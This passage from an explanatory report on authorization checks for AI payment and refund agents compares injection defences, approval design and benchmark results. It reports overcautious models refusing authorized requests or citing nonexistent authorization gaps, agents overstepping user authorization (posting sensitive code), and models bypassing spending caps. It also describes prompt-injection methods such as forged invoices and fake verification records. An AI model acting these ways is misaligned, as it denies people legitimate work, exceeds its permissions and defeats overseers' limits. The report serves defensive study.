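On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded with any of the four models tested, whereas 3.1% to 6.9% succeeded without a defence. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 4 to 14 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues expect the checks to be fast because the solver runs only beforehand, but they report no timings.

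The rules transferred badly to unfamiliar work. Rules prepared on AgentDojo blocked every attack on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended shopping, software and household tasks, but the agent completed only 10% of the harmless tasks. With rules prepared on AgentDyn itself, it completed 60%. A company that adds new tools or tasks will probably need to prepare and review the rules again.

### Comparing the results

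The table gives one or two representative results for each system. The CaMeL figures come from the tests of SARA.

| System | Benchmark and agent model | Successful attacks, without → with | Tasks completed when not attacked, without → with | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 1.63× time |
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same | None reported |
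| CaMeL | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% → 0.1% | 72.5% → 40.9% | 2.1× input text |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 16.1% → 0.1% | 65.0% → 25.3% | 1.7× input text |
| SARA | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% → 0.1% | 72.5% → 66.7% | 1.9× input text |
| SARA | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 16.1% → 0.2% | 65.0% → 56.0% | 2.2× input text |
| ActGov | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 3.6% → 0% | 65.3% → 61.2% | None reported |
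| ActGov | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% → 0.7% | 46.7% → 43.3% | None reported |

Rows from different papers aren't directly comparable. AgentDojo attacks succeeded against the unprotected GPT-4o-mini agent 15.8% of the time in SARA's tests and 3.6% of the time in ActGov's, because the two papers used different attacks and test cases.

Each new system also does well in tests run by its own developers, who had to adapt the competing systems to their setup. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL completed 25.3% of harmless tasks in SARA's tests and none in ActGov's. Such a large difference probably reflects the adaptations as much as CaMeL itself. The broad pattern is more reliable. All five systems stop nearly all the standard attacks and differ mainly in how much legitimate work they block.

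Attacks spread over many steps are harder to stop. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of such attacks, ToolFence reduced their success rate with Qwen3-max from 76.3% to 29.4%, the best result of any defence in the comparison.

### Wrong rules and vague requests

Like any other policy, a derived rule can be wrong even when the code enforces it correctly. If the compiler turns "refund the lamp" into permission to refund the whole order, the monitor will allow a full refund every time.

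The long attacks on ToolFence exploit this weakness. They place consistent false information in several records until a harmful step looks necessary to the task. The model that reviews unforeseen calls then grants an overly broad permission. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between security and usefulness, and suggest adding filters and better-trained models as further layers.

Sometimes the error is in the user's own request, as in an AgentDojo task where the user gives the attacker's account number as that of their "new landlord". Li and colleagues tested the finest level of ToolFence's permissions with 285 unauthorized calls, and only five got through, all from this task. They accept this as a limit of the method, since provenance can't be used to distinguish an account the user chose from one that somebody tricked the user into naming.

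A vague request gives the compiler little information about which actions to allow. "Sort out the complaint about order 50617" could mean a refund, a replacement lamp or an apology. The compiler could allow any refund within the retailer's limits, but then the check adds almost nothing to those limits. If it allows no refund, the agent can't finish the job without further approval.

ToolFence tells its compiler to choose the narrower reading, so a request to book a flight doesn't authorize a hotel reservation. Shi and colleagues concede that ambiguous tasks can lead Progent to grant too much, and that approvals only reduce this risk. The simplest improvement is to have employees give tasks through a form with fields for the order, the amount and the source of the card, so that the compiler has much less to infer.

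### When the right value comes from outside

Much ordinary work requires an agent to use values written by outsiders. For example, an agent asked to pay a supplier's bill has to take the amount and the account number from the bill, which it couldn't do under a rule that rejected every outside value.

ToolFence handles the problem by letting the user name the source the agent may use. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular file, the agent may use the amount and recipient in that file but not a recipient from an email. Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish information that helps carry out a decision from information that can authorize one. For example, the bill can supply an account number but can't authorize a second payment.

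This solution fails if the attacker wrote the bill. A forged invoice with the attacker's account number comes from the source the user named, so its provenance is correct and the payment goes through. Shi and colleagues exclude a comparable attack, in which false information steers an agent to the wrong hotel, because the same information would also fool a person. That exclusion is fair for research on prompt injection, but a company would still lose the money. To catch the forgery, the company needs a separate record of its suppliers' account numbers to compare with the invoice.

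SARA may have the opposite problem. An invoice that reads "please pay $150 to this account" could prompt an action, so the probe would probably flag the account number as an outsider's proposal. SARA's rules would then require support for the number in the user's request, which may be only "pay the invoice". *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* says that SARA doesn't permanently ban values from outside text, and SARA's contract may cover some cases like this. Still, SARA's losses were larger on AgentDyn, where more tasks depend on information found during the task.

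The same difficulty is clearer in Zhang and colleagues' tests of Progent. On AgentDojo, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 81.6% of harmless tasks with Progent, close to the 87.8% it completed without a defence. On AgentDyn, it completed 21.7% with Progent and 76.7% without. Rules derived from a request seem to work well when the request contains most of the details, as it does for the lamp refund, but much less well when the agent has to find them in other people's documents.

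### Where a language model remains in the decision

All five systems use ordinary code to enforce at least part of the decision, but each also relies on a language model for some of the information behind it:

| System | What the language model does | Whether that model can see outside text |
|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | Compiles the rules and reviews unforeseen calls | Not when compiling, but a reviewed call may contain outside values |
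| Progent | Writes and revises the rules | Only when revising |
| CaMeL | Writes the plan and extracts values from text | Only when extracting |
| SARA | Writes the contract, runs the probe and reviews calls | Yes, in the probe and the review |
| ActGov | Fills in facts such as where an argument came from | Yes |

A model's mistake has different consequences in each system. In ActGov, if a model wrongly reports that card 0932 came from the employee's request, the code applies a correct rule to a false fact and allows the refund. In SARA, a model also judges whether the call fits the user's goal, so a wrong judgement can let the call through directly. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* therefore describes SARA as a control without a formal guarantee.

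The retailer can make the most important comparison without a model. As with the original card, the refund service can check the card in the refund against the company's own record, which in this case is the customer's profile. A model is still useful for working out that the employee wanted a refund for the lamp.

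## Amount thresholds and human approval

Some refunds satisfy every written rule and still deserve review, so the retailer wants a person to see the larger ones before they are paid. Refunds up to $200 run automatically, those above $200 and up to $2,000 need a person's approval, and anything larger is refused.

The top band stops the agent from issuing a $5,000 refund even if a person approves it. Reviewers make mistakes, and a ceiling limits the cost of one mistaken approval. An employee with a good reason to refund $5,000 can still do it directly in the payment system.

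### Spending limits before AI

Companies used bands like these long before they had AI agents. With delegated spending authority, a company sets how much each employee may commit alone. A team leader might sign for up to $500 and a department head for up to $10,000, and anything larger goes to someone more senior. With dual approval, a payment needs two people, such as one clerk to enter a bank transfer and another to release it.

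Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, made dividing a transaction among several people part of a formal security model. They argued that military systems mainly protect secrets, while businesses worry more about fraud and error in their records. Their example divides a purchase into four steps: authorizing the order, recording that the goods arrived, recording that the invoice arrived, and authorizing payment. If a different person performs each step, the records should match what happened unless some of those people conspire. An employee who can perform all four can order from a fictitious company and pay it for goods that never arrived.

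The person who approves an agent's proposed refund has to be someone other than the person who gave the agent the task. Otherwise, an employee could tell the agent to prepare a $450 refund and then approve it, effectively performing both steps. Roles don't record who gave the agent the task, so the approval system has to check.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the retailer handles 60 refunds on a busy day: 30 under $50, 27 from $50 to $200, and three above $200. If the agent needs human approval for refunds above $200, a person reviews three that day. Lowering the threshold to $50 raises that number to 30.

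Suppose also that a review takes four minutes and the reviewer costs $30 an hour, so each review costs $2. Three reviews a day take 12 minutes and cost $6, while 30 take two hours and cost $60. The lower threshold has to prevent at least $54 more in bad refunds a day to pay for itself.

The same comparison works for a single refund:

```
review the refund if
    amount × chance it is wrong × chance the reviewer notices
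        > cost of the review
```

With a reviewer who notices 70% of bad refunds, the three sizes give these results:

| Refund size | Assumed average | Share that must be wrong for reviews to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | $25 | 11.4% |
| $50 to $200 | $100 | 2.9% |
| Above $200 | $400 | 0.7% |

If about 1.5% of refunds are wrong, reviewing a refund saves more than it costs, on average, when the refund is above roughly $190, so the $200 threshold is about right. If the share doubles to 3%, the threshold should fall to about $95. A retailer that has just deployed an agent doesn't know its error rate, so it makes sense to start with a low threshold and raise it as reviewers learn how often the agent is wrong.

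This calculation suits ordinary mistakes, which arrive at a fairly steady rate. An attacker who controls the agent will learn the threshold and stay just below it. Suppose an attack starts at midnight, when there are few honest refunds, and a rate limit holds the agent to ten refunds an hour. With the $200 threshold, the attacker takes about $2,000 an hour and reaches the $5,000 daily cap by about 2:30. With the $50 threshold, the attacker takes about $500 an hour. If an alert brings someone in after one hour, the lower threshold saves about $1,500. If nobody looks until 8 a.m., the attacker takes $5,000 with the higher threshold and about $4,000 with the lower one, so two hours of reviews every day have saved only about $1,000.

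Random checks below the threshold are a defence that takes less of the reviewer's time. If the refund service also holds one in ten of the smaller refunds for review, the reviewer sees about nine refunds a day instead of three, which takes about 35 minutes. An attacker who needs 25 refunds of $200 to reach the cap then has a 93% chance of having at least one held. On average, about eight get through before that, so the retailer still loses around $1,700. The refund service has to select which refunds to hold, because an agent that could predict the selection could avoid review.

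### Consent fatigue

People who receive too many approval requests start to approve them without reading, a problem known as consent fatigue. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, predicts that users will face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply. It warns that reflexive approval will then become a security risk of its own, and that authorizing agents' interactions by hand will become unworkable.

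If each review takes four minutes, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need about 67 hours of review a day, or more than eight full-time reviewers. An agent this fast needs limits that people set in advance and software enforces. South recommends that companies govern access through central policies instead of asking users to approve each tool, partly to reduce consent fatigue.

South also concedes that authorization in advance conflicts with least privilege. A limit that covers a whole day's work is wider than any one task needs. The agent may refund up to $200 without asking, even when the customer is owed only $12. Refunds under the threshold therefore need other checks, such as the one against the order's price.

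Fatigue can even make a lower threshold more dangerous. Suppose a reviewer who sees three requests a day notices 90% of the bad ones, but one who sees 30, nearly all of them fine, notices only 50%. These percentages are invented, but they show how the trade works:

| Bad refund | Average loss, asking above $200 | Average loss, asking above $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | $150, because nobody reviews it | $75 |
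| $1,900 | $190 | $950 |

The lower threshold saves $75 on each bad $150 refund and costs $760 on each bad $1,900 refund. It would make sense only if bad $150 refunds were more than ten times as common as bad $1,900 refunds. The retailer can avoid most of this problem by sending refunds above $200 to a separate queue with its own reviewer, so that the rare large requests aren't overlooked among the routine ones.

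### Approving irreversible actions one by one

Individual approval is most justified when an action can't be undone. A preset limit caps the size of a payment but doesn't ensure that the payment is correct. If the retailer recovers 70% of its bad refunds, as assumed earlier, a bad $200 refund costs it $60, whereas a $200 cryptocurrency transfer to a stranger usually costs the full $200. By the formula above, the threshold for irreversible payments should be less than a third of the threshold for these refunds.

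Some irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or changing a supplier's bank details, have no amount, so an amount threshold cannot apply to them. These actions are usually rare, which weakens the argument that approval requests cause fatigue, since a manager who approves two deletions a month has little reason to stop reading the requests.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a precedent in European rules for remote payments. The payer must see the amount and the payee while approving. The approval code works only for that amount and payee, and changing either invalidates it.

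However, "irreversible" is too broad to be the only test. A support agent may send hundreds of emails a day, and it cannot unsend any of them. A person who had to approve every one would soon stop reading them, including the few that mattered. A more workable rule requires individual approval when an action is irreversible and could cause a serious loss, and relies on limits and spot checks for routine messages.

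One approval can cover several similar actions if it is specific enough. Suppose the retailer recalls a $320 chair that 12 customers bought. A manager could approve up to 12 refunds of $320, only for orders that contain the chair, only to the original cards, and only until Friday. Kodathala and colleagues require such a grant to fix every detail except those it explicitly leaves open within a bound, and to limit how many times and for how long it can be used. The manager reads one request instead of 12, and the agent can pay out at most $3,840 under the approval.

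### What makes an approval valid

Approval steps are already common. Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while the agent was running. They argue that an approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce the approval, and only if it covers exactly the action that runs. For a $450 refund on a $600 order, this leads to four conditions:

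- The approval names the order, the $450 and the card, so it can't be used for $950 or for another card.
- It works once and expires soon.
- The refund service pays exactly what the manager approved, even if the agent later sends different details.
- The manager gives the approval somewhere the agent can't reach. A "yes" in the agent's own chat window fails this condition, because the agent may be able to write there too.

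The manager also needs to see the refund's actual details. If the agent writes the text on the approval screen, the manager may approve a refund that differs from the one described.

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up) to meet these conditions. Applied to the $450 refund, it would work as follows:

1. The agent proposes the refund. The gateway, which runs on a separate machine, converts the call to a standard form that includes every argument.
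2. The gateway computes a digest of the form, a short code that changes if anything in the form changes.
3. The gateway builds the approval screen from the same form. The agent's explanation appears in a box marked as untrusted.
4. The manager approves with a passkey, a signing key on their phone, which signs a message that includes the digest.
5. The gateway carries out the refund from the form it stored in step 1.

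Anyone who has the manager's public key can later verify that the manager's phone signed this digest. The signature doesn't prove that the manager saw the right amount, because the phone signs the digest without displaying what it stands for. The manager depends on the gateway to show the correct details.

In an audit of ten agent systems, Kodathala and colleagues found that none produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. In four of the eight systems they could test for it, an action could change after it was approved and before it ran. They could test seven systems for floods of requests, and none limited them within a single run. A company that buys an agent platform with an "approve" button should therefore ask which of these problems the button prevents.

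In tests by its own designers, ASU blocked attempts to reuse an approval or apply it to a different action. These attempts always succeeded when approvals weren't tied to a specific action. A formal proof also shows that ASU blocks both kinds of attempt, under three stated assumptions.

Far fewer attacks succeeded when the gateway, rather than the agent, wrote the text on the approval screen. With a simulated approver that compared each request with the original task, the attack success rate fell from 54% to 3%. When 15 language models acted as approvers, the share of attacks they caught rose from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material.

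No people took part in these experiments, so the figures don't show how well a tired manager would do. ASU caps pending requests and locks out an agent after repeated denials, but flooding a simulated person with requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. Good approval design reduces consent fatigue but doesn't remove it, so the number of requests still matters.

In these tests, the separate phone added no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation screen on the agent's own machine. The phone should still help if an attacker takes over that whole machine. A retailer with a small budget should probably fix what the screen shows before buying extra devices. Neither measure affects refunds below the threshold, because those don't need human approval.

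### Changing the limits

An attacker who can raise the agent's limit from $200 to $10,000 can make refunds up to the new limit without anyone's approval. Changes to the limits therefore need at least as much protection as the payments they control, and their approvals should meet the same conditions. Each approval should name the account, the old limit and the new one, and cover only that change. The software should install exactly the version that the approver saw. The agent's account should have no permission to edit the rules or the list of approvers.

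In the Clark-Wilson model, the person who certifies a program, and so decides which users and data it may work with, may not run it. For the retailer, this means the employees who set refund limits should not be able to issue refunds, either directly or through the agent.

The rule has to cover more than the $200 figure, because someone can weaken the check just as effectively by raising the daily cap, adding a friend to the list of approvers, or switching the policy to log-only mode. But one person should be able to lower a limit or stop the agent immediately, because waiting for a second approver during an attack costs money, while an unnecessary stop only delays some refunds.

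Small increases to a limit can add up. If a manager approves a 20% increase every month because customers complain about delays, a $200 limit passes $1,200 after ten months. A fixed ceiling that only a director can raise prevents this. For temporary needs, such as the weeks after a holiday, the increase should have an end date so that the old limit returns automatically.

Policy Authority's *AI Agent Governance* recommends that each agent have a written mandate with an owner, value limits and prohibited actions. It also recommends testing whether those limits hold, on the grounds that a limit that is written down but not enforced is not a control. The publisher promotes a governance platform, but this advice is sound whatever software a company uses.

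### Who answers for a wrong payment

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises banks, payment companies and other financial firms in the UK. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on November 24, sets out what the FCA expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that offer AI agents in financial services. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm built the AI system or bought it. They must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has and what controls it needs, in normal operation and under stress.

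The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who send their own agents. According to Albu, a firm should work out how to recognize an agent and what the customer has allowed it to do. The firm should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities would follow if it did.

*FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that, for consumers, the FCA emphasizes clear limits on agents. *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) describes separate consumer guidance that includes both approaches discussed above: approving each transaction, or letting the agent act within preset limits.

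A firm's responsibility to its regulator does not determine who bears the loss from a particular payment. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a UK security think tank, gives the example of a small business that lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster's invoice contains hidden text with new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. UK banks must refund payments the customer did not authorize, but customers can give consent in advance, so the bank can argue that the business authorized this payment. A separate scheme reimburses customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, but its rules don't make clear whether tricking a customer's software counts.

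The exact wording of a limit may matter in such a dispute. RUSI distinguishes between authority to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details and wider discretion to choose recipients. A business that gave its agent only the narrower authority would have a rule that could have blocked the payment, and would probably have a better argument that it never consented to it.

The law firm Pinsent Masons considers it unclear whether the consumer, the AI developer, the payment provider or the merchant is liable. Another law firm, Ashfords, notes in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* that the government consulted in July 2026 on whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change for payments by agents.

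Retailers that aren't financial firms must still follow UK consumer law when their AI agents handle refunds. The consumer organization Which? reports that the Competition and Markets Authority holds a retailer responsible for its agent even if another company designed it, and that fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The government guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* recommends that someone with suitable experience regularly review the agent's conversations with customers, including whether it applies the right time limits and refund amounts.

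Such a review can find errors that amount thresholds miss. If the agent wrongly refuses a $300 refund, or offers $30 instead, it never requests approval for an amount above $200, so no reviewer sees the mistake. The thresholds protect the retailer from paying too much, but someone must also check refusals to protect customers from receiving too little.

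## Model judgement compared with enforced checks

Models have become much better at recognizing bad payments, so a retailer might reasonably hope to skip the runtime check and rely on a support agent with a good model never to try refunding $9,500 to a stranger's card. A check takes work to build and maintain, and a badly written one blocks honest customers.

### How well models handle payments alone

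*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) provides the best evidence for trusting the model. It gave 12 models small budgets to buy financial data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The agents paid in real digital dollars, and ordinary code compared every charge with the seller's quote, the delivery and the agent's expense report.

Three models, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, each passed all but one of the 80 payment tasks, and none of them overpaid, paid twice or broke a budget. GPT-6 Astra met sellers' traps 127 times and fell for none of them. Other models did much worse, especially on the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers:

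| Model | Calculation tasks passed (of 27) | Budget tasks passed (of 27) | Adversarial tasks passed (of 26) | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 26 | 27 | 26 | $1.15 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25 | 27 | 26 | $0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26 | 27 | 25 | $0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 27 | 7 | $0.44 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 20 | 2 | $0.07 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every budget task but only seven adversarial ones, so a company can't judge from a model's routine work how it will handle a cheat. Nine times, a seller asked Sonnet to pay again for data it had already bought, and it paid every time. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine.

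Across the 12 models, repeat charges and prices above the seller's own list accounted for 112 of 141 successful scams. Ordinary code can catch both by comparing each request with the agent's receipts and the listed price, and Chen and colleagues recommend these checks even though the best models did well without them. The check for repeat charges has to compare the seller as well as the item. In one task, Opus correctly refused a repeat charge and bought the same document from another seller, and a check that blocked every second purchase of the document would have blocked this legitimate one.

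The benchmark's developers work for BlockRun, and they accessed all 12 models through its service. They ran each task once per model. Even GPT-6 Astra, which had no failures in 127 encounters, could have a true failure rate of up to about 2.4%.

### Attackers who keep trying

Models have also become more resistant to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in Anthropic's tests, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for an earlier Opus model.

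A fixed set of scenarios probably understates the risk from attackers who can keep changing their approach. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation. Still, even at a 0.5% success rate, 200 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success, and sending 200 messages to a support agent takes little effort.

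A model may also fail to respect a spending limit it can change. According to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten leading models bypassed user-set policies to lift spending caps. This supports the earlier advice to keep limits where the agent's account can't edit them.

### Overstepping without an attacker

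An agent that resists attackers may still exceed its instructions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents did something the user had not authorized. In one task, a user asked for help with a programming error and allowed the agent to consult a forum. The agent found the right fix but also posted a reply containing the user's sensitive code.

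Researchers from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases. They deliberately left the unauthorized actions technically possible, as a broad role would. They tested four models, each with two reasoning settings and three agent frameworks, in 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, setting and framework.

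Combinations that completed more tasks overstepped about as often as the others, and more reasoning barely changed the overall rate (19.1% compared with 19.3%). In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or a tempting shortcut, than after a malicious injection (23.5% compared with 17.6%).

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they asked the user a question before finishing, compared with 21.6% of runs where they did not. It is unclear whether asking caused the difference. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both asked a question and overstepped, it asked only after overstepping.

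Zhang and colleagues started from cases in which an agent had already gone wrong and built a source of pressure into every task, so the 19.2% figure doesn't measure how often agents overstep in everyday work. Another limitation is that a language model judged the runs, although it agreed with a human reviewer on 97 of 100. The comparisons within the study are more informative than the overall rate, and they suggest a company can't solve this problem by buying a more capable model or paying for more reasoning.

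A narrower role would prevent some of these failures. An agent without permission to post on the forum can't leak code there. It is harder to stop the agent in the earlier example from refunding a lamp when the customer asked only about delivery, because that agent needs refund permission for other customers.

### Telling the model who is authorized

Perhaps models make poor authorization decisions because they lack the necessary information. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined four related open-source systems for running agents and found that none gave the model a reliable user identity or a list of what the user may do. It then tested whether this information would help.

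The benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios in an invented consulting firm. In one pair, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a memo, including sending a client's contact list to a named person. The memo has the same wording in both halves of the pair, but a different author. The agent should send the list if the author is a colleague whose identity the system has verified, and refuse if the author is an unverified outsider. Other pairs vary the user's permissions. A model passes a pair only if it gets both halves right, so a model that always obeys or always refuses scores zero.

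Siu and colleagues tested ten models with no authorization information, then with labels for each text's author and a list of the user's permissions. They also calculated what would happen if a perfect check blocked every unauthorized call:

| Condition | Authorized requests completed | Unauthorized requests refused | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authorization information | 61% | 40% | 5.8% |
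| Author labels and permissions | 63% | 86% | 49% |
| The same, with a perfect check | 63% | 100% | 63% |

Without the information, a model can't distinguish the authorized request in a pair from the unauthorized one, so it can pass the pair only by chance. When given it, models refused far more of the unauthorized requests but completed hardly any more of the authorized ones.

Models differed greatly even when they had the information. GPT-5.4 and three others refused at least 98% of unauthorized requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorized ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of the authorized requests but refused only 32% of the unauthorized ones. The tests date from April and May 2026, and newer models may do better.

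### Why a check cannot repair a refusal

An action goes through only if two things happen:

```
the action runs if
    the agent calls the tool
    and the check allows the call
```

A check can change the result only by blocking a call. If an agent wrongly refuses a customer's $64 refund, the payment system never receives a request, so even a perfect check can't correct the mistake. This is why the pass rate in the table stops at 63%, the share of authorized requests that the models completed.

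Siu and colleagues reviewed 500 of the failures on authorized requests. In 22%, the model refused because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, even though the user had permission. In another 12%, the model reported a missing authorization without any basis in its instructions. Some failures occurred because the test stopped each run after five turns. Excluding those raises the completion rate with full information from 63% to about 67%.

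Adding a check can therefore change which model a company should choose. Without one, Grok 4.20 passed only 17% of pairs. With a perfect check, it would pass 79%, more than GPT-5.4 or the other very cautious models. Real checks are imperfect, particularly when they must trace an instruction to its author, so a company should still consider how often a model makes bad requests. But once a reliable check covers the worst requests, extra caution in the model may mostly prevent legitimate work.

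The retailer can also let customers request refunds without using the agent. A web form for damaged items could send requests to the same refund service, which would apply the same rules. A customer with a valid claim could then get a refund even if the agent did not issue one.

### The APort Vault test

The largest direct comparison of agents with and without a check comes from Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*. It began as a public contest with $6,500 in prizes, in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make payments its policy prohibited. The contest produced 4,371 usable attacks from 1,128 sessions, at five policy levels:

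| Level | Payments the policy allowed | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to $50,000, to anyone | 709 |
| 2 | Up to $2,500, to three approved recipients | 938 |
| 3 | Up to $500, to one approved recipient, with a daily cap | 578 |
| 4 | Up to $1,000, to one approved recipient, with caps and audit codes | 1,293 |
| 5 | None | 853 |

Uchibeke then replayed the attacks against 14 models from eight companies in a simulated bank, keeping each attack at its original level. Each replay used either the attacker's last message or the whole series of messages. In half of the planned runs, every payment the model requested went through. In the other half, a check based on the Open Agent Passport, described earlier, compared each request with the policy before any money moved. In all, 225,964 runs finished.

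Levels 2 to 4 give the most useful comparison, because those policies allowed some recipients and prohibited others:

| Runs at Levels 2 to 4 | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Agent requested a payment | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| At least one payment went through | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Money went to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The totals differ because some models lacked complete results with the check. Among 68,970 combinations of model, attack and replay method that finished both with and without the check, money went to a forbidden recipient in 105 without the check and in none with it.

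Without the check, only 0.18% of runs sent money to a forbidden recipient. Of these 140 payments, 112 came from eight sessions in which attackers included a forged record showing that the bank had already verified the recipient. Seven of the 14 models accepted the forgery at least once. The check stopped this attack because it compared the recipient with the approved list and ignored the conversation.

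### What the zero measures

Uchibeke, whose company develops the check, designed, ran and analysed the test alone. This is a serious conflict of interest, but it is partly mitigated because ordinary code counted the bad payments from the recorded tool calls, and Uchibeke has published the runs and scoring code so that others can repeat the count.

The score of zero is limited evidence because the check blocks payments to recipients missing from the approved list, and the test counts payments to those same recipients. A check that works as designed should therefore score zero almost by definition. The test does show that thousands of attacks exposed no flaw in this implementation, but it provides little evidence about whether a company's rules are the right ones. The simulated bank also had only one way to pay, so an agent couldn't bypass the check by another route.

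The result says even less about amounts. The check evaluated 25,640 payment calls at these levels and denied 187:

| Reason for denial | Calls |
|---|---|
| Forbidden recipient | 148 |
| Invalid amount | 17 |
| Exceeded a limit | 13 |
| Missing audit code | 9 |

The amount rules should work just as reliably, since comparing two numbers is no harder than searching a list. But the test barely covered them, and its main result would not include an excessive payment to an approved recipient.

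Srivastava and Paul's *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) describes a genuine seller who delivers what the agent ordered but charges 30% above the listed price. The seller passes every identity check. Six of the benchmark's 20 classes of fraud have this form, so a retailer that protected its agent only with a list of approved recipients would miss all six.

The check didn't reach zero by blocking everything, since 25,370 runs included payments. Of these runs, 24,814 were at Level 4, where the policy allowed documented transfers to one recipient. Some of the payments may have been ones that nobody owed. Uchibeke began every run with an attack and did not test ordinary requests, so the rate at which the check wrongly blocks them is unknown. A retailer could estimate it by running its rules in log-only mode on a few weeks of real refunds.

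The Level 1 results show that the check depends completely on its policy. The policy at that level allowed payments to anyone, so the check let through 1,912 of the 1,928 calls it evaluated. It worked correctly but gave the bank almost no protection against the attackers. The choice of model mattered far more at this level. Across models, the share of runs in which an unprotected model requested a payment ranged from zero to 42.4%.

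The tested version also differs slightly from the published one. At Level 4, it required a confirmation code that the published rules do not enforce, so the result for that level doesn't fully apply to the published version.

### Five models that also reached zero

Five of the 14 models sent no money to forbidden recipients at Levels 2 to 4 without the check. A company that chose one of them would have had the same result on these attacks without having to maintain a check.

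The test can't statistically distinguish these models from the check. The check had no failures against attacks from 790 sessions, which Uchibeke calculates is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.38% per session. A model that also had no failures on those sessions has about the same upper bound.

However, the check and the models differ in why their zeros might last. The check will give the same answer to new attacks, because the attacker's wording isn't one of its inputs. The models' zeros show only that these particular attacks failed. Participants wrote nearly all of them in one week in March 2026, against the agent in the live contest, and nobody adapted them to each of the 14 models. No single attack at these levels beat more than five models, so an attacker may need a new approach for a new model, and replaying old messages can't produce one.

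A company also changes its model more often than its refund policy. If it relied on the model to enforce the policy, it would have to measure how easily each new model can be persuaded to break the policy. A check outside the model doesn't require this testing.

### The live contest

*Before the Tool Call* reports that attackers in a live contest succeeded in 74.6% of attempts at Level 1 and in none of 879 attempts at Level 5, which carried a $5,000 prize.

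The same check ran at both levels, so the comparison is between two policies. Level 1 let the agent pay anyone, and Level 5 did not let it make any payments. A service account whose role omitted payments would also have scored zero in 879 attempts, without any check of amounts or recipients. The result is good evidence for removing permissions that an agent doesn't need, but it provides almost no evidence about instance-level authorization.

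In the contest, the check denied 2,419 requests across all levels. It denied 1,453 of them (60%) because the agent lacked the permission, which is what a traditional role check tests. It denied another 412 because they named a forbidden recipient, which a role check could not have caught.

In the later replay, Uchibeke ran the Level 5 attacks without the check, and 5,362 of 22,320 runs made a payment. That figure overstates how easily attackers can fool a model, because the instructions at this level told the model to call the payment tool and promised that a guard would intercept the call. The result does show a practical danger in telling an agent that a check will catch its mistakes. If the check is then switched off, the agent may be less careful than one that was never told about it.

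### Enforcement software can fail too

The case for enforcement assumes that the software follows each decision to allow or block an action. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having three models each handle 100 retail tasks twice, once with the action approved by a person and once with it rejected. None of the 300 rejected actions went ahead, and the models left only seven of the 300 approved ones unfinished.

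Some of the surrounding software was less reliable. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, recorded people's approvals but failed to run 336 of 672 approved actions after certain pauses. Google's agent framework lost one of two approved cancellations whenever both approvals arrived in a single reply. The fault in these cases was in the software that schedules approved work, since the model had already requested the right actions.

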